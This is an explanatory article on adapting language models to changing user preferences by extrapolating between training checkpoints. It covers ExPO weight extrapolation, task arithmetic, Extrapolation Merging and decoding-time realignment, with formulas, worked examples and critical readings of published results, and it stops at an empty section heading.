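# Adapting language models to changing preferences by extrapolating between checkpoints

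## What does it mean to extrapolate between two versions of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, building each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is called a *policy* when it is viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers in most models now in use. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a *checkpoint*.

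Extrapolating between two checkpoints means subtracting the weights saved before a stretch of training from those saved after it, then moving the later weights further in the direction of that difference. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no new data or further training. It also raises the hope that extrapolation alone could keep a model up to date with users' changing preferences.

### How preference training produces the two checkpoints

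Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave two plain sentences about Bush and his terms in office.

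Those later stages begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. The resulting checkpoint usually becomes the *reference model*, which is the starting point for preference training.

A *preference pair* consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one an annotator preferred. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, note that these judgements are cheaper and easier to collect in bulk than expert-written answers. A *reward model* is a second network, fitted to many such pairs, that gives any response a single score. Fitting usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Under this model, a response that scores one point higher than another has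 a 73 per cent chance of being preferred.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher. With nothing to restrain it, this process would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so the training objective subtracts a *KL penalty*:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β lets training increase the reward even when responses become less coherent. The penalty also keeps responses varied. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that without the penalty, the best policy under the objective puts all its probability on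 the single highest-scoring response to each prompt.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) works towards the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the policy π on the pairs themselves, by minimising

−log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

where π_ref is the reference model. The loss falls as the policy comes to favour the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model did.

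Either route gives developers two checkpoints from a single line of training: the reference model, with weights θ₀, and the preference-trained model, with weights θ₁. The difference between their weights, θ₁ − θ₀, is the *preference direction*.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Every point on the straight line through the two checkpoints has the form

θ(λ) = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀)

The number λ is the total strength. The formula returns the reference model at λ = 0 and the preference-trained model at λ = 1. Values between 0 and 1 *interpolate*, and values above 1 *extrapolate*. Many papers instead use an extrapolation coefficient α = λ − 1, which is measured from the preference-trained model, so α = 0.3 and λ = 1.3 describe the same model.

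The method predates its use on preferences. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) treated the weight change from fine-tuning on any task as a vector that one can scale, add or subtract, with the scale chosen on held-out validation data. Applying the method to preferences also requires validation data, because the formula doesn't determine how large λ should be, so one has to try several values and measure the results.

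Interpolation is better understood than extrapolation. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, mixed supervised fine-tuned models with their preference-trained successors and found that the mixtures usually earned reward scores between those of the two originals. A mixture can also outperform both originals. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on text from single years, averaged the weights of the earliest and latest, and tested the average on the years between. On a task of classifying political affiliation, the averaged model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.78, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the two models it was made from and 0.83 for models trained on the year being tested. An extrapolated model's behaviour is harder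 to vouch for because it has a trained model on only one side, whereas an interpolated model lies between two.

Extrapolation can be applied to the two models' weights, as in Zheng and colleagues' ExPO, or to the probabilities the models assign to each next token, as in Liu and colleagues' decoding-time realignment.

A toy case helps to fix the arithmetic. Suppose a model's answers average 200 words before preference training and 150 after it, because the annotators liked brevity. Halfway along, at λ = 0.5, one would expect about 175. At λ = 2 the weights have moved twice as far as training moved them, and the aim is an average of 100. (Actual preference training more often lengthens answers. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs, Zheng and colleagues count an average of 319 tokens in the preferred responses and 277 in the others.)

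The answers may not actually be 100 words long. Extrapolation moves the weights in a straight line, but the network combines them through many layers of nonlinear operations, so equal steps in the weights need not produce equal changes in length. Even in the toy case, length can't keep falling at the same rate, because the answers would have zero words at λ = 4 and minus fifty at λ = 5, which is impossible. Real models can depart from a straight-line relation much earlier. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from a model trained on 40 per cent of their preference data, a very small α made its answers much longer without any lasting gain in reward. Extrapolating between two fine-tuned models that came from different base models made the output collapse.

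The preference direction includes every change that training made, not just the change in length, so a model extrapolated to give 100-word answers may also omit caveats that users valued.

### Three ways in which a user's wishes can change

To say that preferences change is to say one of three rather different things, and extrapolation is not equally suited to all of them.

A user may want more or less of a quality that training has already instilled. For example, someone who was content with 150-word answers may now want 100. The preference direction already covers this change, so only λ has to be adjusted. Liu and colleagues show the effect of different values of λ with a request for help making a fake credit card. The reference model gave the steps. At λ = 1, the model warned that this was a crime. At λ = 10, it still refused, but its sentences had begun to lose coherence. They propose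 setting λ separately for individual users, prompts or tasks. Adjusting a quality in this way is the most natural use of extrapolation, although someone still has to find out that the user's preference has changed.

Changing the mixture of trained qualities requires more than one direction. Suppose that the same preference training made answers both shorter and more formal, and a user wants them shorter but less formal. No value of λ can do this, because λ scales both changes together. The developer needs a separate direction for each quality, each with its own coefficient. *PEO* (Liu, 2025) trains one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then combines the two weight changes in adjustable proportions. The mixture a user wants can also change over time. *PREFER* (2026), a study of personalised review summaries, simulates a reader whose interest shifts steadily from one aspect of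 the reviews to another over a fixed window. If there were a usable direction for each aspect, a developer could try the same arithmetic for every mixture along the way.

Finally, a user may want something new, or the opposite of what they wanted before. *SPRInG* (2026), a paper on personalised writing, simulated an abrupt change by replacing one user's data with another's for two periods and then switching back. If both checkpoints were trained on the first user's data, the difference between them contains no information about how the second user differs.

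A reversed preference is the more dangerous case because it can still lie on the line through the two checkpoints. In the toy case, a user who now wants 250-word answers corresponds to λ = −1. Extrapolating to that point might work, though with no better guarantee than at λ = 2. But a developer can't tell from the two checkpoints that the preference has reversed, and continuing in the old direction will shorten the answers of a user who wants them longer.

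### The claim and the evidence it would need

In PEO's abstract, Liu promises "dynamic adaptation to diverse user preferences at inference time without retraining", that is, while the model is in use. Diverse preferences are not the same as changing ones. The experiments train on a fixed set of labelled responses and score fixed measures of helpfulness and harmlessness, so adapting there means choosing among mixtures of qualities already trained. A stronger claim is easy to read into such language: that extrapolating between successive checkpoints yields continuing adaptation. A developer would train on one season's feedback and then on the next, extend the line from the first checkpoint through the second, and expect the result to suit users in the season after. In symbols,

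predicted θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

With α = 1 this assumes that the next change will repeat the last one, in size as well as direction.

Successive checkpoints can differ for two unrelated reasons. Suppose one checkpoint's answers average 175 words and the next one's average 150. Users may have wanted 125 words all along, in which case extrapolating to 125 reaches their preference before training does. Or users may have wanted 175 words in spring and 150 in summer, with each checkpoint matching the preference at the time. Extrapolating to 125 is then a forecast of what users will want in autumn, and it fails if they are still happy with 150. The checkpoints could look identical in both cases. An experiment that holds the preference fixed can repeatedly confirm that extrapolation works in the first case without providing any support for it in the second.

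To test whether extrapolation can anticipate changes in preferences, researchers would take the checkpoints up to some date, fix α before seeing anything more recent, predict the next checkpoint, and score it against preferences that users express afterwards. The predicted checkpoint would have to beat the latest existing one, since otherwise the extrapolation added nothing. Comparing it with a model trained on the new feedback would show how much of the possible gain it captured.

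Two studies have run parts of such a test. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses two earlier checkpoints to predict a later one and finds that moderate extrapolation raises scores on competition mathematics, while too much lowers them. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) fits a trend to the first 75 steps of training and compares its predictions with the actual checkpoints up to step 500. The further ahead it predicts, the more the predictions differ from the actual weights in direction and magnitude. This is the right kind of comparison, but both studies concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The correct answers to these problems do not change over time, so the results are evidence about whether a model's weights change linearly during training, but not about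 whether users' preferences change that way.

Nylund and colleagues updated a news summariser fine-tuned on 2012 data for each year from 2013 to 2016, and its performance on those years improved. However, the update used unlabelled text from the target year, and they reported the best result from a sweep of coefficients for each target. The method therefore used some information from the period it was meant to reach. The experiment also tested adaptation to changes in language and news, which may or may not resemble changes in what people want from an assistant.

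Work on changing preferences tends to rely on fresh feedback rather than extrapolation. In one of its simulations, *COPE* (2026) replaced each user with another partway through training. The personalisation score dipped slightly, then recovered as the model trained on the new users' feedback. In PREFER's simulation, the system's estimates lag behind the reader's real interests because feedback arrives only after each interaction. This lag could be measured to test extrapolation: if extrapolation anticipates where preferences are heading, an extrapolated model should lag behind a user with changing preferences less than a model that waits for feedback.

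## How does extrapolating the weights work?

The best-known method for extrapolating a preference-trained model's weights is ExPO, short for "model extrapolation". Zheng, Wang and colleagues first posted the paper as *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) and published a revised version at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, as *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025). For the main experiment, the first version gives the share of the preference data that each model had seen, while the ACL version gives the share of training steps each had taken. These measures are equivalent because the full run goes through the data exactly once, so 20 per cent of the steps covers 20 per cent of the data.

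### Building and choosing the extrapolated model

Starting from the reference model (θ₀) and the preference-trained model (θ₁), the developer works through these steps:

1. Compute the preference direction, Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀.
2. Pick a few values of α and build a candidate model for each, with weights θ₁ + αΔθ.
3. Have every candidate answer the same held-out prompts.
4. Score the answers with a reward model and average the scores for each candidate.
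5. Keep the candidate with the highest average, or try more values of α close to it.

The arithmetic is the same for every weight. If preference training moved one weight from 0.500 to 0.504, then extrapolating with α = 0.5 moves it to 0.506. The result is an ordinary model of the same size as the two checkpoints, so it runs in existing software and takes no more compute per answer.

Zheng and colleagues worked mainly with Zephyr 7B, which Hugging Face trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with preference labels from GPT-4. To choose α, they held 1,000 instructions out of training and scored the answers with a reward model built on Mistral 7B. For a version of Zephyr that had completed a fifth of its training, they first tried α = 2, which scored well above the unextrapolated model, and α = 4, which scored below it. They then tried 1 and 3, which both scored lower than 2, and finally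 2.5, which scored higher than 2 and which they kept.

Each trial took about five minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU, so the search used about half a GPU-hour. Training the model for a fifth of the run took about 2.5 GPU-hours, compared with about 12 for the full run. The search also needs less hardware than training because it only runs the model. A single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough to search with a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas training one typically takes eight A100s.

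No step in this procedure trains any weights, but step 4 requires a reward model fitted to earlier judgements. In the early version, Zheng and colleagues list this reliance on an outside reward model as a limitation of the method. It matters more when preferences change, because a developer who searches with a reward model fitted to last year's judgements will find the α that last year's annotators would have liked best. The scores will not show that users' preferences have changed since then.

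### Extrapolating from an unfinished training run

ExPO's best-known claim comes from an experiment that tested how much preference training extrapolation can replace. Zheng and colleagues trained three models from the same supervised fine-tuned model, for 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the full run's 478 steps. They extrapolated these three models and the fully trained one, then tested both the original and extrapolated versions on AlpacaEval 2.0. For each of the benchmark's 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo judges how likely it is to prefer the tested model's answer to one from GPT-4. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

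In the ACL version, the supervised fine-tuned model had a win rate of 4.7% and a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%.

| Share of training steps | Best α | Win rate, before → after | Length-controlled win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 5.9 → 17.9 | 10.4 → 16.3 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8.6 → 22.7 | 12.9 → 21.3 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 12.1 → 17.7 | 14.6 → 16.6 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 14.7 → 18.0 | 17.3 → 20.2 |

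With extrapolation, the model trained for a fifth of the run overtook the fully trained model on the length-controlled measure, scoring 21.3 per cent against 17.3. The other two unfinished models fell slightly short of the fully trained model on that measure and overtook it only on the raw win rate, which partly rewards the longer answers that extrapolation tends to produce.

The four-point lead is probably real, but it isn't overwhelming. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 20 per cent has a standard error of up to about 1.4 points, and for the difference between two such rates it could reach two points. Zheng and colleagues also used a single random seed to generate the answers. When the fully trained model is extrapolated too, the lead shrinks to 1.1 points, which could easily be noise. A cautious reading is that extrapolating after a fifth of the training gave about the same result as extrapolating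 after all of it, with roughly a quarter of the computation.

The best α falls from 8 to 0.3 as training goes on. Zheng and colleagues explain that a model trained for longer has moved further from its starting point, so the same α carries it a greater distance. The best α for one checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to the next, even within a single run.

The range of α values that improve the model also narrows with more training. For the model trained for 10 per cent of the run, α = 8 was best, but α = 5 and α = 10 also gave large improvements. For the 40 per cent model, α = 0.5 was best, and α = 0.6 scored worse than no extrapolation.

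Training a model for longer before extrapolation did not reliably make the extrapolated model better. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the direction, Δθ. After very little training, Δθ is a noisy estimate of what the annotators preferred. In the early version, extrapolation raised the reward score of a model trained on 5 per cent of the data from 3.13 to only 4.79 on the held-out instructions, whereas the model trained on 20 per cent reached 6.08. More training makes Δθ less noisy, but the model also learns accidental features of the preferred answers, such as their length.

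The early version uses the 20 per cent model to test whether ExPO only makes up for overly cautious training settings. Raising the learning rate or going through the same data more times increased the reward before extrapolation, but it stayed below what ExPO achieved with the default settings. Extrapolating these more heavily trained models also produced lower peak rewards. Zheng and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the models began to write much longer answers at small values of α without earning much more reward.

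### Why a longer step can help

Zheng and colleagues justify the extra step with a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance. Let Ω(θ) be how well a model with weights θ satisfies the preference. Nobody can write this function down, but the average score from a reward model can stand in for it. For small α,

Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α ∇Ω(θ₁)·Δθ

The gradient ∇Ω(θ₁) points in the direction in which Ω rises fastest from θ₁. If its dot product with Δθ is positive, Ω is still rising along the preference direction, so a small enough step forward improves the model.

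ExPO never computes this gradient. The ACL version instead takes the slope at the starting point θ₀, assumes that it still holds at θ₁, and estimates it from the improvement that training produced:

∇Ω(θ₀)·Δθ ≈ Ω(θ₁) − Ω(θ₀)

The right-hand side is positive whenever training improved the model. Together, the two formulas imply that extrapolating by α should add α times the gain from training, so an α of 0.3 should add another 30 per cent of that gain.

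The published reward scores on AlpacaEval can be used to check the approximation. Full training raised Zephyr's score from 3.42 to 6.16, a gain of 2.74, so α = 0.3 should have added 0.82, but it added only 0.36. For the 40 per cent model, the formula predicts a gain of 1.18 and the measured gain was 0.98. It predicts 3.20 for the 20 per cent model, which gained 2.25, and 4.40 for the 10 per cent model, which gained 2.60. The approximation correctly predicts a gain in all four cases, but the predicted gain is 1.2 to 2.3 times the measured one. Some overstatement is expected because the search looks for the point where the score stops rising.

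The straight-line formula also has no best value of α, because it predicts that increasing α always improves the model. A best value exists only because of the curvature that the formula leaves out, so ExPO has to search for it.

The argument depends on the weight change being small, which is likely in preference training because the KL penalty discourages large moves, learning rates are low, and runs often last only 400 or 500 steps. Zheng and colleagues measured the change in Zephyr using the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two sets of weights. The distance was 0.988 from the pretrained model to the supervised fine-tuned one, but only 0.036 from the fine-tuned model to the DPO model.

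These distances suggest something else about the preference direction. The pretrained model and the DPO model are 0.989 apart, which is almost exactly what Pythagoras's theorem gives for two steps at right angles. Preference training therefore did not simply carry on in the direction of fine-tuning. (The calculation is rough, since the published figures summarise many separate weight matrices.)

But a change in the weights can be small compared with fine-tuning and still be too large for a linear approximation. The move of 0.036 tripled Zephyr's win rate, from 4.7 to 14.7 per cent. The approximation's accuracy depends on how sharply Ω curves along Δθ, which the norm doesn't measure. The interpolated mixtures made by Zheng and colleagues test the approximation more directly, and their reward scores rose steadily from λ = 0 to λ = 1. But that steady rise doesn't rule out the scores levelling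 off or falling just beyond λ = 1.

The argument also assumes that training stopped before reaching the optimum. At a peak of Ω the gradient is zero, and no step improves the model. An unfinished run meets this assumption. Extrapolation also improved the fully trained Zephyr, so Zheng and colleagues infer that released models may not be fully optimised.

The KL penalty offers a second explanation, because it holds training back from the highest reward on purpose. At the weights where expected reward − β × KL is greatest, the slopes of the two terms cancel out:

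∇(expected reward)·Δθ = β ∇KL·Δθ

Moving further from the reference model normally increases the KL divergence, so both sides are positive and the reward is still rising. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore gain reward from a small extrapolation. The gain would come from loosening the penalty, so the model would take on some of the risk the penalty was meant to limit.

The remaining assumption is that Ω still rises along Δθ once the model has reached θ₁. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think the direction of DPO training might persist. In DPO, each preference pair pushes the weights, and the push weakens as the model learns to rank that pair correctly. The paper studies a linearised model, in which each pair always pushes in the same direction. If some change of weights can rank every pair correctly, the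 direction of Δθ settles as training continues, and a small number of hard pairs come to determine it. Extrapolating from a late checkpoint would then take the weights roughly where more training would have taken them.

Real training runs may end long before the direction settles. Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,000 pairs. The top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11 per cent of the accumulated push at first and 40 to 44 per cent after 1,000 passes through the data. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they saw such concentration within three passes, but Zephyr's run makes only one pass.

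The direction that best fits the training pairs also differs from the one that best serves the people whose preferences they record. In the linearised theory, more training brings Δθ closer to the direction that separates preferred from rejected answers by the widest margin. If the preferred answers are usually longer, that direction will partly favour length. This would explain why Zheng and colleagues got worse extrapolations from extra passes through the data, even though the theory implies that those passes make the direction more settled.

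The choice of models also matters. In the early version, Zheng and colleagues tried pairs other than a fine-tuned model and its preference-trained successor, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. Extrapolating from the pretrained Mistral 7B through its instruction-tuned version lowered the reward score. Extrapolating from one release of OpenChat to a later one, or from Gemma 7B to Gemma 1.1 7B, brought no improvement. Their explanation for the last two pairs is that the later model was probably not trained from the earlier one. Ω may then peak somewhere between the two models and already be falling at the second, even if the second is the better model.

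It is harder to follow changing preferences by extrapolating between two successive releases of a product if the developer didn't train the second from the first. The difference between their weights then includes the effects of any other differences between the training runs, as well as the change in preferences.

### Results on public models

Zheng and colleagues also applied ExPO to twelve models that other groups had already released: two versions of Zephyr, three sizes of Tülu 2, two versions of Starling, three sizes of InternLM2, a Mistral model from Snorkel AI, and a version of Llama 3 8B. The models ranged from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. Their makers had used different kinds of preference training, including DPO on a fixed data set, repeated rounds of DPO, and online RLHF.

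According to the ACL version, ExPO consistently improved these models, by up to 4.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 0.37 points on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that a GPT-4 judge scores out of ten. Typical gains were smaller, and even the largest AlpacaEval gain was well below the 8.4 points that the 20 per cent model gained. This fits the idea that ExPO helps less once training has produced most of the improvement it can.

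For each public model, the search covered only α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Seven of the twelve did best at 0.5, the top of the range: all three Tülu 2 models, all three InternLM2 models and one Starling. A higher value might have improved them further, or might have pushed them past the point where performance drops sharply, which the 40 per cent Zephyr reached at 0.6. The other five did best at values from 0.1 to 0.3, so no single setting would have suited all twelve.

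Preference training sometimes lowers a model's scores on unrelated tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. Zheng and colleagues found that ExPO can increase this loss even as it improves preference scores. The added loss was usually smaller for the public models than for the partly trained ones.

The evidence best supports the narrow claim that a finished chat model can often gain some reward by moving further along its own preference direction. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 and kept the preference the same. In the Zephyr experiments, even the source of the judgements hardly changed, since GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and GPT-4 Turbo judged the final answers. Between these steps, α was chosen using a fixed reward model.

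Work from 2026 applies weight extrapolation to newer training runs, mostly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* includes ExPO among its baselines. *Correctness vs Efficiency* extends the line between two checkpoints of a coding model until the model's output breaks down. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* reports gains for coefficients between 0.5 and 2.5 but unstable results above that. These studies are only indirect evidence of how well ExPO would work on a recent chat model trained on people's preferences.

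### Task arithmetic and Extrapolation Merging

ExPO is a special case of task arithmetic. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* calls the weight change from fine-tuning a *task vector*. Subtracting it steers the model away from the task, and adding several vectors can improve several tasks at once. ExPO measures its vector from the supervised fine-tuned model instead of the pretrained one, and its only operation is multiplying that vector by 1 + α.

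Task arithmetic also includes analogies. If task A is to task B as C is to D, then adding the difference between the vectors for A and B to the vector for C can improve performance on D, without any training data for D. Extrapolation with α = 1 resembles an analogy in which the earlier checkpoint is to the later one as the later one is to the next. In an ordinary analogy, though, researchers know the fourth task in advance and can test the new model on it, whereas a developer forecasting next season's preferences doesn't yet know what they will be.

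Adding vectors works best when the change for one task doesn't affect the others. Sasaki and Sato argue that DPO suits this because the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt share many tokens. Much of the answers' influence on the weights therefore cancels out, and the change is concentrated in relatively few weights. In their GPT-2 experiments, which used separate sets of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, they measured 11 to 35 times less interference between the two tasks with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. Some interference remains, as the alignment tax in larger models shows.

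In *Extrapolation Merging*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine extrapolation with the older practice of averaging models. They apply it to supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, so they use no preference data. They fine-tune a pretrained model on 52,000 instructions with GPT-4's answers and keep the two checkpoints that score best on a set of benchmarks. They extrapolate each of these away from the pretrained model, trying values of α from 0.1 to 0.5. Finally, they take a weighted average of the two best extrapolated models, trying nine weightings.

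Their case for extrapolation is algebraic. They assume that the fine-tuned model is a mixture of the pretrained model and some unknown, stronger model. Solving the mixture formula for the stronger model's weights gives the ExPO formula. With α = 0.5, for example, the fine-tuned model is two-thirds of the way from the pretrained model to the stronger one. However, the algebra holds for any two models and any positive α, so it can't establish that the extrapolated model is stronger. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that both extrapolation and merging lack rigorous mathematical proof.

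The whole procedure reduces to task arithmetic with two vectors. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the differences between the two checkpoints and the pretrained model, and let w be the weight on the first extrapolated model. The merged model is then

θ_pretrained + w(1 + α₁)τ₁ + (1 − w)(1 + α₂)τ₂

For three of the four models that Lin and colleagues tested, the best average gave 90 per cent of the weight to the better of the two extrapolated models. For the fourth, it gave 80 per cent. For Qwen2-7B, whose two values of α were 0.5 and 0.1, the 90 per cent weighting amounts to 1.35 times one checkpoint's vector plus 0.11 times the other's.

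They tested each model on five benchmarks, covering school and university-entrance exam questions, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. These are the average scores:

| Pretrained model | Best fine-tuned checkpoint | Weighted average of the two checkpoints | Best single extrapolation | Extrapolation Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68.10 | 68.23 | 70.92 | 71.33 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 69.61 | 69.67 | 71.76 | 72.48 |
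| Llama 3 8B | 41.60 | 42.02 | 42.20 | 42.83 |
| Mistral Nemo | 48.58 | 48.53 | 48.79 | 49.09 |

Averaging the two checkpoints without extrapolating them achieved little. Extrapolation alone produced most of the gain for the two Qwen models and somewhat less than half for the other two. Merging added the rest.

The gains were uneven across benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Qwen2-7B's entire improvement came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where its score rose from 42.76 to 60.80. Most of Qwen1.5-14B's gain came from questions in China's university entrance exam, where its score rose from 67.60 to 80.08. Jumps that large on a single test may be due as much to the model putting its answers in the expected format as to any new ability.

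Extrapolation also magnified losses. Fine-tuning had lowered Qwen2-7B's score on CMMLU, a Chinese test of general knowledge, from 83.10 to 80.77, and extrapolation lowered it further, to 79.90. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Fine-tuning had made that model worse at mathematics and on one coding test, and every increase in α made it worse still.

The smaller gains may be overstated, because Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoints, α and the weighting using the same benchmarks on which they reported their results. Picking the best of many candidates on a test inflates the winner's score on that test. This effect is unlikely to explain the gains for Qwen2-7B, Qwen1.5-14B and Llama 3 8B, where all 27 weightings beat the original checkpoints. For Mistral Nemo, only two of the nine did, and the selection could explain its improvement of half a point.

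Lin and colleagues counted correct answers in exams and coding tests, whereas Zheng and colleagues used a reward model to estimate whether people would prefer the answers. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict, with Zheng and colleagues failing to extrapolate from the pretrained Mistral 7B through its instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning on worked answers may well move a model towards correct answers in the expected format without moving it towards the answers people like best.

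## How does extrapolating the output probabilities work?

A developer can also extrapolate the probabilities that the two models give to each next token, without changing either model's weights. Liu and colleagues' decoding-time realignment (DeRa) works this way. ExPO relies on a straight-line approximation near the trained weights, whereas DeRa starts from an exact result about the policies that preference training aims for. But applying that result to real language models requires two approximations.

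### The same reward with a weaker penalty

Preference training looks for the policy π that maximises the expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. Take a single prompt and write r(y) for the reward of response y. The best policy is

π₁(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model, π_ref(y), by exp(r(y)/β), which favors responses with higher rewards. It then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

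The proof is short. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π₁(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π₁)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π₁, so π₁ is the best policy.

Now suppose the developer had trained on the same reward with a penalty of β/λ. The best policy would have been proportional to π_ref(y) exp(λr(y)/β). The formula for π₁ shows that exp(r(y)/β) equals Z π₁(y)/π_ref(y). Substituting this, and dropping the power of Z because it is the same for every response, gives

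π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ) π₁(y)^λ

This is a *geometric mixture* of the two policies. In logarithms it becomes

log π_λ(y) = log π_ref(y) + λ[log π₁(y) − log π_ref(y)] + constant

which has the same form as the line through two sets of weights, with log-probabilities in their place. If the developer trained with β = 0.1, then λ = 2 gives the policy that β = 0.05 would have produced, and λ = 0.5 gives the one for β = 0.2. Extrapolation therefore imitates training with a weaker KL penalty. The reward has dropped out of the formula, so the developer can compute the mixture without a reward model or new judgements.

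The derivation also shows which changes in preference this kind of extrapolation can follow. If the right reward changes from r to r′, the mixture gives the right policy only when r′(y) = λr(y) + c, where c is the same for every response to a prompt. When λ is positive, this means users still rank the responses in the same order and with the same relative gaps, but care more or less about the differences. A complete reversal, r′ = −r, also satisfies the condition at λ = −1, but most other changes do not.

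This assumes that π₁ is the best policy for r, but in practice training only approaches that policy. The formula still works for any pair of models, because any π₁ is the best policy for the reward β log(π₁/π_ref), known as the *implicit reward*. But the implicit reward includes any unintended effects of training, so extrapolation amplifies those as well.

### A three-token example

Suppose only three tokens could come next. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the preference-trained model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

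| Token | Reference model (λ = 0) | Preference-trained model (λ = 1) | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

At λ = 2, each token's weight is the square of its new probability divided by its old one. The weight is 0.6²/0.5 = 0.72 for token A, 0.30 for B and 0.05 for C. The weights add up to 1.07, so dividing each by 1.07 gives the probabilities in the table.

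Training multiplied the odds of A against C by 2.4, from 2.5 to 6. Each further unit of λ multiplies them by 2.4 again, to 14.4 at λ = 2 and about 34.6 at λ = 3. Token B's probability falls, even though training left it unchanged, because A's share grows. Extrapolating the probabilities themselves would give C a probability of zero at λ = 2 and −0.1 at λ = 3, which is why the method works with logarithms.

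In software, the calculation uses *logits*, the raw scores that a model computes for every token before the softmax function converts them into probabilities. Liu and colleagues show that the token-level mixture is the softmax of λ × (new logits) + (1 − λ) × (old logits). At λ = 2, the calculation doubles the new model's logits and subtracts the old model's.

### Why mixing token by token is only an approximation

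The exact result concerns whole responses, and computing it would require adding up a weight for every response the model could write. DeRa instead applies the formula to one token at a time and normalises at every step.

A two-token response shows what this leaves out. Suppose both models are equally likely to choose X or Y as the first token. After X, they assign the same probabilities to the second token. After Y, the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the preference-trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

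The token-by-token method picks X and Y equally often at any λ, because both models give them equal probability as openings. In the whole-response mixture at λ = 2, the continuations of Y have a total weight of 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64, compared with 1 for those of X, so 62 per cent of responses should start with Y. A policy trained with a weaker penalty would learn to start with Y more often than X because higher reward is available after Y.

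At λ = 3, the correct share for Y is 74 per cent. At λ = 0.5 it is 47 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that the token-by-token method gives. In this example, the approximation is much more accurate for interpolation than for extrapolation.

*Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) proves, for a closely related mixture, that exact sampling requires a correction at each token for the reward that later tokens will bring. The uncorrected rule is exact only at the last token. One can approximate the correction by generating many partial responses in parallel, weighting them, and replacing the rest with copies of the promising ones. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this technique to combine models. It takes more computation, and the benefit may be small. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), a similar correction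 mostly changed the wording of answers, not performance on the task, compared with the simple token rule. However, that test multiplied probabilities without dividing by any, so it is weak evidence about λ above 1.

Even the simple rule doubles the memory and the time per answer, because the computer must hold both models and run both for every token. Liu and colleagues also tried mixing the weights of the two models, which needs only one model at a time, but the results were worse. They suggest using DeRa to find a promising penalty and then retraining the model once with it.

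### What DeRa's experiments found

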